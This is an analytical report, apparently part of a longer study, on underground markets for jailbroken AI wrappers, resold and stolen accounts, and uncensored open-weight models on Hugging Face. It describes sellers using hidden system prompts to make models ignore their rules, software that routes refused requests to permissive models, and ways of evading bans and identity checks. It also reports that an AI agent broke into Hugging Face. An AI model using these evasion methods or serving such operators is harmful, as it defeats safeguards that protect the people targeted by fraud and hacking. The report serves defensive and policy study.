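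A better measure would be the difference in price between two products that are alike except for their safeguards. Suppose an ordinary account sells for $20 and an otherwise identical one with looser limits sells for $140. The $120 premium is roughly what buyers will pay to avoid refusals and bans. But it would fall if somebody released an equally good uncensored model, even if no company had relaxed its safeguards. The premium therefore measures how hard it is to get forbidden material from any source, and is a poor measure of how well a particular company's safeguards work.

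The Cambridge index of fake account prices shows that researchers can track an underground market daily. Phone verifications are much simpler to compare than AI services, though, since a code either arrives or doesn't. An index for AI services would need regular test purchases to check whether the product exists, which model it uses and what it refuses to do.

Dupont proposed a different indicator in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*: the share of products on underground markets that sellers describe as using AI. Sellers have no reason to hide this, since they think it attracts customers. Dupont acknowledged that advertising isn't the same as adoption, but the share would still help explain a fall in the premium for unrestricted access. If the share rose as the premium fell, safeguards might be failing, whereas if it fell too, customers might just have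 lost interest.

For ordinary fake engagement, the premium for a model that never refuses should be close to zero, because a mainstream model will write the comments. If sellers of product reviews paid much more for such a model, that would be good evidence that refusals cause them more trouble than the content of their requests suggests.

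## Sellers of unrestricted chatbots and resold accounts

People who pay for "unrestricted AI" usually get a mainstream company's model with a hidden instruction telling it to ignore its rules. Some sellers run an open-weight model instead, and some take the money and deliver nothing. Other sellers offer ordinary accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and similar services, at a discount or in countries those services don't cover. Ordinary accounts are probably more useful than unrestricted chatbots to somebody who runs fake profiles.

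### The market in 2023

WormGPT made unrestricted chatbots famous in the summer of 2023. Its developer built it on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, and shut it down after the journalist Brian Krebs revealed who was behind it.

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is a study of WormGPT and its competitors. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, and counted 212 malicious services in all. Only 14 of the services were for sale. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where anyone can publish a chatbot that runs on another company's model.

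The researchers traced these products to eight models. Four came from OpenAI, two came from Anthropic, and only two were open-weight. They usually found the model's name in source code, network traffic or the page that hosted the chatbot. For three products, they also trained a classifier to identify which model wrote the answers. In tests, 87% of its identifications were correct.

Most of the 212 products were for hacking; 93% could write malicious code, 42% phishing emails and 17% scam websites. Lin and colleagues weren't looking for fake engagement tools, so they can't say how many existed. But they did search BlackHatWorld, a forum about manipulating search engines and social media, and found none of their 25 listings for the paid services there.

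A monthly subscription cost between $65 and $199, and WormGPT charged €109. Lin and colleagues found that two cryptocurrency addresses used by WormGPT received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month. That is more than the roughly $10,000 a month that the Riga researchers traced to one seller of fake engagement, but it is a small business, since the total would pay for about 240 monthly subscriptions at WormGPT's price. The number of customers is unclear because the average Bitcoin payment was about $990 and the average Ethereum payment was $27, neither of which is close to the monthly price.

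### What buyers received

Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Forum members had made the same complaint about WormGPT, so its sellers may have earned part of their revenue by cheating buyers.

The researchers did obtain nine other products, seven by paying and two as free samples. They sent each one 31 malicious requests three times. The table shows the results for the seven products with a price in dollars. Code counted as usable if it compiled and antivirus scanners didn't flag it, and an email counted as usable if it was easy to read and passed a spam filter.

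| Product | Price | Model | Usable code | Usable emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 63% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 52% | 67% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 52% | 27% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Uncensored Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% |
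| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

Price did not predict quality. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all used GPT-3.5, yet the share of their code that was usable ranged from 67% to 5%. The difference presumably came from the instructions each seller gave the model, which are most of what a wrapper service adds.

The emails are the closest thing in the study to spam. WolfGPT's did best largely because they were short, averaging 67 words against 196 for the other products, and so contained fewer words that trigger the spam filter. A customer could get the same advantage by asking any chatbot for a shorter email.

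The products' phishing emails were also less convincing than older ones. Lin and colleagues showed a mixture of emails to 83 people in the United States, who recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by these products and 69% of those from before GPT-3.5. Neither set showed the sender's address, which people often rely on outside an experiment.

Many of the free chatbots still had restrictions. When the researchers asked them for a phishing website, 55% of the answers on Poe and 48% on FlowGPT were refusals on ethical grounds.

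The models in the study are long out of date, so its scores don't show what a buyer would get today. But its data on how long the products lasted is still informative. By March 2024, only four of the nine products still worked, although 24 of the 25 adverts were still up. Three products had stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models that January, and two when their websites went offline.

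Counting adverts or brand names can make the market look bigger than it is. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, names six smaller tools as examples of the variety on sale that year. Two years earlier, Lin and colleagues had found that five of the six were not operating. Other sellers may have revived the names, and Rapid7 warns that many such brands are short-lived shells.

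### WormGPT's successors

The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended. The Record describes two later versions examined by the security company Cato Networks, one advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. The first used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the second appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's Grok. In both, the seller had written a system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) to make the model ignore its rules. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered The Record's questions.

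Sellers of such copies typically charged €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and some offered a private installation for €5,000. If the model is Mixtral, which anyone can download, the buyer is paying mainly for the set-up.

Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, reviewed the market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro. They found that new brands had stopped appearing every week and that a handful of established sellers now dominated. Most of these sellers offered what the researchers call jailbreak-as-a-service, which is access to a commercial model with a method for getting past its refusals. They found no criminal group running a competitive model it had built itself. Training such a model costs far more than exploiting one that somebody else has paid for.

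Their main example is Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month. Its seller claims to run an uncensored model on private machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that it forwards requests to one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's Gemini, and disguises where the answers come from. If so, a buyer who chose Xanthorox for privacy is sending requests to a large AI company through a criminal middleman who can read them.

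Rapid7 described a less settled market in June 2026, with services that often changed their names and prices that moved with takedowns and fraud. Both accounts can be true if a few sellers last while many others come and go. Neither company reports how many customers the lasting sellers have.

### Kriminal and Luciferus

Kriminal, one of the newer products, shows that a wrapper service needs little of its own. ThreatDown, the business arm of Malwarebytes according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), examined it in August 2026. Kriminal's operators had denied on one criminal network that it was a jailbreak wrapped around somebody else's model. But ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that the website's code lists xAI as the main supplier for all chats and names other suppliers for models from Mistral and Meta. Kriminal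 also offers Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how the operators get access to it.

The list is better evidence than usual because the operators wrote it for their own use and included links to the pages where they top up their credit. ThreatDown also asked the chatbot what model it was and got the answer "Grok 4", but the code lists only versions of Grok 3. This mismatch shows why a model's description of itself is weak evidence, as ThreatDown acknowledges.

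Kriminal has a limited free version, and its paid plans range from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 a month for about 1,800. Customers can also pay ten cents a message, or fifteen for Claude. They pay in cryptocurrency through a company that doesn't check their identity.

These prices are very high for fake engagement. At ten cents each, a month of 30,000 replies would cost $3,000, about 1,250 times the $2.40 it would cost with GPT-6 Luna. A careful buyer could fit the whole month into the $34.99 plan by asking for 50 comments in one message, as the Kenyan marketer did with tweets, but the mainstream model would still be much cheaper.

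Kriminal's website advertised more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages sent, according to ThreatDown. That is only about eight messages per user. At ten cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840. The operators could have invented both numbers, though they had no obvious reason to make their product look so little used.

ThreatDown nevertheless describes Kriminal as dangerous and one of the most popular tools of its kind, on a page that advertises a longer report with the warning "You have six months to prepare." Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) also insists that the threat is "not speculative". Both companies sell protection from the attacks they describe. Much of their information comes from advertising by criminals, who also benefit if readers believe the products are powerful. The most trustworthy claims are those that go against this shared interest,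 such as the finding that Kriminal owns no model, or that others could check, such as the supplier list in its code.

In August 2026, Sophos found a chatbot called Luciferus advertised on a hacking forum. Its seller presents it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify the claim about the model, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026). Sophos's researchers think, with low confidence, that the seller runs a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

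The seller's inconsistent prices are another reason for doubt. The forum advert lists three plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the seller's website lists three under other names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos tried the cheapest plan and asked for a simple program to control somebody else's computer. The chatbot supplied code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus complies with such a request but not whether its code works.

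| Product | Advertised price | Apparent model | Evidence | Can the model's owner cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT copy, 2024 | Typically €60 to €100 a month | Mixtral | Cato Networks' analysis | No, if self-hosted |
| WormGPT copy, 2025 | Typically €60 to €100 a month | Grok | Cato Networks' analysis | Yes |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Probably Gemini, perhaps others | Trend Micro's analysis | Yes |
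| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok | The website's code | Mostly |
| Luciferus | $22 to $75 a month | Possibly Qwen | Sophos's low-confidence judgement | No, if self-hosted |

### How many offers are scams

Security companies often warn that much of this market is fraudulent, but they rarely measure how much. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a website that uses a variant of the WormGPT name and claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure they treat with suspicion. Rapid7 writes of "scam-of-the-month" services. Neither says what share of offers are scams.

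Lin and colleagues came closest to measuring how often sellers fail to deliver. They paid ten sellers and got nothing from three. With only ten purchases, that 30% failure rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The purchases also date from 2023, when sellers were rushing to exploit WormGPT's fame. A new round of test purchases, like those the Riga centre makes every year for fake engagement, could include fifty one-month subscriptions at $50 each. That would cost $2,500 and narrow the range considerably.

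The figure would also depend on what counts as a scam. A buyer of Xanthorox gets a working chatbot, but apparently not the privately hosted model the seller promised. If that is a scam, scams may well make up most of the market, since Rapid7 believes most of the sellers have no original model.

### What happens when a supplier cuts off a wrapper

Wrapper services are vulnerable to losing access to the models they resell. If xAI closes Kriminal's account, Kriminal's customers immediately lose its main model. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the sellers' system prompts and cancel their access. Kriminal attaches the same instructions to every request, so its traffic has a recognisable pattern even though its customers ask for different things.

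In the 2023 market, this dependence let OpenAI end WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT by retiring two old models, without having to find the sellers' accounts. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT consisted of source code that called a particular OpenAI model, and their sellers evidently didn't adapt it.

A more determined operator can replace a supplier quickly. ThreatDown concludes that the service is resilient because each of Kriminal's suppliers sees only part of the operation. The payment company sees a payment but not what it bought, and the company hosting the website doesn't see what the models are asked to do. That seems right if the suppliers never talk to one another, but the AI company receives the jailbreak and the customers' requests, which is enough to justify closing the account.

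The harder problem is that banned operators can return. Anthropic describes a middleman that gave life-science researchers access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Some of these customers did sensitive work on viruses and disliked being blocked, so the developer added a feature that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

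This middleman had automated displacement. Its software noticed refusals and chose another model or opened another account, so customers didn't have to. A wrapper for fake engagement could do the same, using the cheapest mainstream model for almost every comment and an uncensored one for the few that the mainstream model refuses. The mainstream company would see only the harmless requests.

Sellers who host an open-weight model don't have this weakness. Alibaba, for example, can't switch off a copy of Qwen running on someone else's machine. That may explain the appeal of Luciferus, and it fits ReliaQuest's report that forum members increasingly prefer models that a company can't cut off. If AI companies get better at finding wrappers, more sellers will probably switch to hosting their own models, accepting a weaker model because it will keep working.

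### Accounts below the official price

Many buyers don't want a special chatbot. Rapid7 says that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services are often the default at the cheap end of the market, and it considers stolen accounts an overlooked part of the trade. Sellers offer subscriptions that somebody else pays for and API keys, which determine whose account is charged for usage.

Some of this access comes from infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, session tokens and other secrets from an infected computer. Session tokens keep a user signed in to a website, so a thief with a valid one may not need the password or the code sent to the owner's phone. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which criminals released in August 2026. It found thousands of working tokens for technology and AI companies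 and dozens of valid programming keys.

Okta sells software that manages logins, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise stolen ones. The "thousands" also include general logins for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which the thieves may have wanted for other purposes. The dozens of AI keys are a smaller but more relevant figure. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* explains that the criminals released this data as a free sample to attract subscribers. They may well keep the more valuable logins for paying customers.

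Anthropic reports that hackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack further targets. A stolen key's owner is billed for its use, and at first the activity appears to come from a legitimate business.

Other sellers get their access by abusing free offers. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reported in August that Okta had found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. One, Poison Claude, sold discounted access to Claude and paid for it with free credit that cloud companies give new customers. OffSeq's *How fake signups drive AI fraud*, which summarises Okta's research, puts the discounts at 70% to 90%. It attributes demand to cost, restrictions in places such as China, and a desire for anonymity.

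These services are a poor choice for anonymity. Poison Claude's operator, for example, can read every customer's prompts. Some resellers also sell the conversations. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them to train its own models. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, allegedly set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records itself. A reseller with this second source of income can charge customers less than it pays for access.

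The amount of business these sellers do is hard to estimate. Sophos saw two new sellers offering access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and both quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other forum members. These endorsements are weak evidence of actual sales, because people in this market fake reviews for a living.

Short comments cost so little to generate that a reseller's discount wouldn't matter much to the operator of a fake network. As with the Chinese dating-app studio, the operator is more likely to use a reseller to get access from an unsupported country or to return after a ban.

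### The accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba

Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of using fraudulent AI accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Qwen. This is the largest documented use of such accounts, and it is unrelated to fake engagement. The copying technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models, but Anthropic forbids others to use Claude this way and doesn't offer Claude in China.

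Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to this campaign. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic had already described an earlier part of the campaign in a letter to US senators, attributing 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

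The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added, but they imply that daily traffic rose sharply. The letter's figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day. For the total to reach 151 million by the end of July, the average after 5 June would have to be at least 2.2 million a day, unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

The first of the two main groups had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second group. Some accounts in that group also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that a reseller was serving several customers at once. Anthropic had described a similar number of accounts, about 24,000, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax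 in February (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

On the peak day, the AI accounts averaged about 850 exchanges each. At that rate, one account could write the 30,000 replies that 1,000 fake profiles post in a month in about five weeks. An operator who needs thousands of social media accounts may therefore need only one or two AI accounts, and losing them to a ban would be a minor inconvenience if a reseller had replacements ready.

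Alibaba doesn't appear to have answered the accusation publicly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the company had no comment. By the next day, it hadn't replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba gave no immediate response when Anthropic published the larger figures in September.

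Others have defended Chinese companies. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation was standard in the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold China back. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a similar claim about Moonshot and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

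Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it benefits if American politicians treat distillation as a security threat. It attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" but hasn't published the account records that outsiders would need to check the attribution. Anthropic can count the exchanges directly, but it has to infer who was behind them.

Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If that is right, even buyers of ordinary chatbots can't always be sure which model they are using. Kriminal's operators are accused of a similar deception on a far smaller scale.

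### A market in checked identities

AI companies can respond to resale by checking who their customers are. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require account holders to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. The check makes new accounts harder to obtain, but it also raises the value of accounts that have already passed.

The verified-access accounts advertised at $140 and later $600, if they exist, are an early sign of this. ReliaQuest traces the interest to a forum thread in which one member argued that verified access was the only stable option, because even the smartest model was useless if its restrictions couldn't be bypassed. Several others then asked how to get an account. The seller who responded openly welcomed customers with malicious plans, and may have been either unusually frank or trying to attract gullible buyers.

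A seller could get an account with verified access to an AI model by stealing it, paying somebody with real credentials to apply, or faking the identity check. Rapid7 describes services that use face swaps and synthetic video to get past the identity checks of banks and other businesses, and ReliaQuest found face-swap software on sale for $800. Neither company shows that anybody has used these tools to get verified access to an AI model, but a seller who did could spread the cost over many accounts.

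A check that criminals can evade may still be worthwhile if it makes each lost account expensive. Suppose that an AI company bans an operator's account every week, and that the operator has to buy a replacement each time. The yearly cost depends on what the company demands from new customers:

| What a replacement costs | Cost of 52 replacements |
|---|---|
| $0.26, the average price of an American phone verification | $13.52 |
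| $140, the first advertised price of a verified-access account | $7,280 |
| $600, the later advertised price | $31,200 |

A phone check adds very little to the cost of being banned. A convincing identity check could add more than a seller of cheap comments earns, although an extortion gang could easily afford it. The company also learns whose identity was used, so it can refuse further applications in that name and ask how the account changed hands.

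The table is based on the company noticing the abuse within a week. If it takes six months, as it did with AkiraBot, the operator needs only two accounts a year, which would cost $1,200 even at $600 each. A strict identity check therefore does little on its own if the company is slow to find and ban abusers.

Demand for checked identities also depends on what the check unlocks. Looser limits on finding software flaws are valuable to a hacker but useless to someone who sells restaurant reviews. If a company required the same check for every account, review sellers would have to buy checked identities too, as would honest customers who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over.

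## Uncensored models on Hugging Face: who makes them and who uses them

Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing open-weight models, has thousands of uncensored models that anyone can download for free, often without logging in. Someone who wants a model that rarely refuses therefore doesn't need a criminal seller or a verified identity. Anyone who has a model's parameters can alter them so that it stops refusing most requests but keeps most of its other abilities. People use these models to write erotic fiction, test security software or chat in private, and CopyCop very likely uses them too. Researchers know a good deal about who makes these models but much less about who uses them.

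### Hobbyists and repackagers

The AI security company 10a Labs published the most detailed survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies. Repackagers store a model's parameters less precisely so that the file fits on an ordinary computer. This hardly changes how often the model refuses.

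Most makers appear to be hobbyists. At least 1,055 accounts published an original model, and 61% published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts do it, but three produced 52% of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public, so its output partly reflects what people want to run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes repackagers as a new layer of the whole open-model economy, between the companies that train models and the people who use them.

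Making an uncensored model used to require some knowledge of how language models work internally. In November 2025 a free program automated the job, and output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and one account altered 72 models in 79 days. Many originals are altered versions of the same few popular models, so users' choice did not grow in proportion to output.

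More supply doesn't seem to have created the demand, either. 10a Labs also counted new applications that use uncensored models on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The number rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the growth sped up several months before the new program appeared. 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, the software that CopyCop's operator apparently used, which had made such models easy to install.

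### Why the counts differ

Other counts of uncensored models are quite different. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports more than 6,500.

| Source | Date of count | Total | What it includes |
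|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Deliberately altered models since 2024, their copies and mixtures, and 178 harmful datasets |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Text models without proper safeguards, and their copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models described with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with a tag meaning that somebody removed the safeguards |

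Copies make up much of every total that can be broken down. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found, 8,647 were compressed copies, leaving 2,951. Of Sokhansanj's 8,608, at least 4,609 were in the format that repackagers mostly use, leaving at most 3,999. These remainders are much closer to 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals than the full totals are.

But the dates also differ. At 89 originals a month for 22 months, 10a Labs would have counted only about 1,960 by the end of October 2025. The two earlier studies had therefore found 1.5 to 2 times as many models by an earlier date. 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024, which explains part of the difference, and differing definitions probably explain much of the rest.

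Lin and colleagues count models that never had safeguards as uncensored. A developer first trains a model to continue text, and later teaches it to hold a conversation and decline some requests. A model published after the first stage doesn't refuse requests, because it was never trained to. Mistral 7B, the most downloaded "uncensored" model in their study, is one of these, and is an ordinary product of the French company Mistral AI. 10a Labs wouldn't count it, because nobody removed safeguards from it.

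Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" can also include models that aren't uncensored, since a model that plays characters well may still refuse as often as any other. A count of tags, by contrast, misses models that nobody has labelled. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an unmodified open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but if they are right, a hacker could manage without an uncensored version.

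### How well the researchers checked

10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results in a single pass, which filtered out 30% of them as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the survey's error rate is unknown. The unknown error rate matters more for the judgements about what applications are for than for the broad pattern of many makers and few repackagers.

Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on the links between models, assuming that a model derived from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. It labelled 98.85% of their test models correctly. They then sent harmful requests to 84 models it had labelled uncensored, and reported that all 84 labels were correct. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.5%, or some 400 of the 11,598. The classifier did make mistakes elsewhere, such as labelling one of Meta's safety-trained Llama models uncensored,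 apparently because its description included a warning about unpredictable output.

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. Eighteen of the 20 have names that make the missing safeguards obvious, and none has a name that mentions role-play. The test is good evidence that models labeled uncensored usually are, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of the role-play models in the total. The journal published a two-page notice on Sokhansanj's article in January 2026.

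Download figures are even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Ten models account for almost half of that total, and most of the ten are general-purpose models, such as Mistral 7B, whose safeguards nobody had removed. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than a single ordinary model from Alibaba had received. Sokhansanj also attributes 9.2 million downloads to the largest repackager but only 2.76 million to all models in the format that repackagers mostly use, and these two figures are hard to reconcile.

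Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work for Hugging Face, warn that automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses. One person may also download the same model many times.

### What users actually get

Uncensored models still refuse a fair number of requests. Lin and colleagues sent 55 forbidden requests to each model they tested, and Sokhansanj sent 50. The table shows how often the models complied.

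| Requests | Uncensored models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, all requests | 69% | 23% |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% |
| Sokhansanj, all requests | 80% | 19% |

The researchers chose these requests to provoke refusals, so the figures don't show how often either kind of model would refuse an ordinary request, such as one to praise a rucksack. They do suggest that an operator who wants forbidden political material or scam messages would gain a lot from switching to an uncensored model. Someone who wants abusive or sexual messages would gain less from a typical uncensored model and might need one made for that purpose.

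Switching to an uncensored model can also make the output worse. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6% of the altered models' answers were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, and another 0.6% were errors. The ordinary models produced neither. If the same rate applied to the 30,000 monthly replies of a 1,000-account network, about 780 of them would be nonsense. Short comments are easier to write than the test answers, so the true number may be much lower. Still, for an operator who posts text without reading it, switching could easily add more nonsense posts than the few refusals it removes. This fits Recorded Future's suspicion that uncensored models partly caused CopyCop's mistakes.

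### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37%, security tools 16% and programs that process documents another 16%. Sexual role-play and storytelling account for 92 applications, nearly 6%, and nine are dedicated malware generators. Most of the 1,643 applications have hardly any audience. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of seven each.

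GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% were labelled ambiguous, but the survey had no category for harmless programs, so this group would include even a tool that summarises somebody's own documents.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower rate of malicious use in a smaller set. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and only 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Both studies' percentages could be accurate, since they used different search terms and covered different periods, but the lower one has the advantage that people checked it.

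Sexual content looks far more important in makers' descriptions of their models. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for stated uses, and a model could have several.

| Stated use | Share of the 11,598 models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 44% |
| Sexual or dark role-play | 30% |
| Sexual content | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 20% |
| Violent content | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 7% |
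| Hacking and security | 4% |
| Medical questions | 3% |
| Hateful speech | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 2% |

The same study found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and 37 of them offered sexual role-play. That share is probably too high for the whole market, because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only adult chatbots. The share on GitHub is probably too low, since people who want an erotic story are more likely to visit a website than to publish code. The evidence suggests that sex and unrestricted conversation are the main attractions and crime is a smaller one.

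Few companies rent out uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on a large marketplace in October 2025. But 10a Labs describes a lawful service that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored model. That is twice the price of GPT-6 Luna but far less than the ten cents a message that Kriminal charges. Customers in the legal market therefore pay little extra to avoid refusals, at least if they will accept a less capable model.

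### Lawful reasons for wanting fewer refusals

Writers and role-players want scenes that mainstream chatbots decline or tone down. Most of this is legal, and a novelist has good reason to want a convincing villain. But Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that had started removing scenarios involving child sexual abuse, while some users looked for ways around its rules.

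People who defend computer systems have the most practical complaint about safeguards. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. This failed, according to Boudier (2026) in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, an article on Hugging Face's blog. 华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, quotes the company's explanation that the analysis required real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. It worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords were sent outside the company.

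Hugging Face has an interest in this story, since it exists to distribute open models. GLM-5.2 was also an ordinary model, not an uncensored one, so the case shows that a defender may need lighter safeguards than the leading companies offer, but not that a defender needs a model with none. Verified access is also meant to give defenders lighter safeguards.

The start-up Abliteration sells an uncensored model to security teams. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the company took GLM-5.3 and removed its refusals, although the product still won't write about self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that a US company was selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

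Privacy is another common reason for using uncensored models, as it is on underground forums, though an ordinary open-weight model is just as private. A user may want both privacy and fewer refusals, for example to ask an embarrassing question without leaving a record or being lectured.

Some people object to companies building their values into models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes refusals, calls them "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing them just turns a model into "an answering machine". Sokhansanj's test gives this objection some support. One of its "unsafe" requests was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Such a poem breaks Chinese rules but is ordinary political expression in most democracies, and a European who downloads a Chinese model may reasonably want it to write one.

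The models that would write the poem were also much more willing to help with fraud, because the alteration isn't selective. Sokhansanj suggests models that communities or individuals can adjust to their own values, so that people don't have to choose between somebody else's rules and none. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, also wants a middle way, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), which summarizes Stokel-Walker's article. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that the benefits of stripped models don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody can control a model after its release.

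Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Most of it may well be legitimate, but the application counts don't support the claim that most of it is research. General chat is the largest category on GitHub, and sexual role-play is the largest on the web.

### No visible market for spam

None of the categories in these studies covers spam or social media automation. Lin and colleagues list ten stated uses for models, and none of them is fake engagement. They also read 32 listings about uncensored models on three criminal forums, and the listings were mainly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The text of the 10a Labs survey has no such category either. It mentions 110 applications that connect to Telegram, but describes them as chatbots and hacking tools that people talk to, not as accounts that pretend to be people.

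10a Labs names a group as small as the nine malware generators, so it would probably have noticed a large group of public spam tools. But it could easily have put a few dozen in a miscellaneous category. If 2% of the 1,643 applications were for fake engagement, there would be only 33.

Operators could use uncensored models heavily without appearing in these data. An operator who makes money from a spam bot has no reason to publish it, and developers who want a good reputation on GitHub wouldn't label a project as one. A model also needs no special training to write a two-sentence comment, so nobody would describe a model as suitable for it. The operator can connect a general-purpose model to the software that already runs the accounts.

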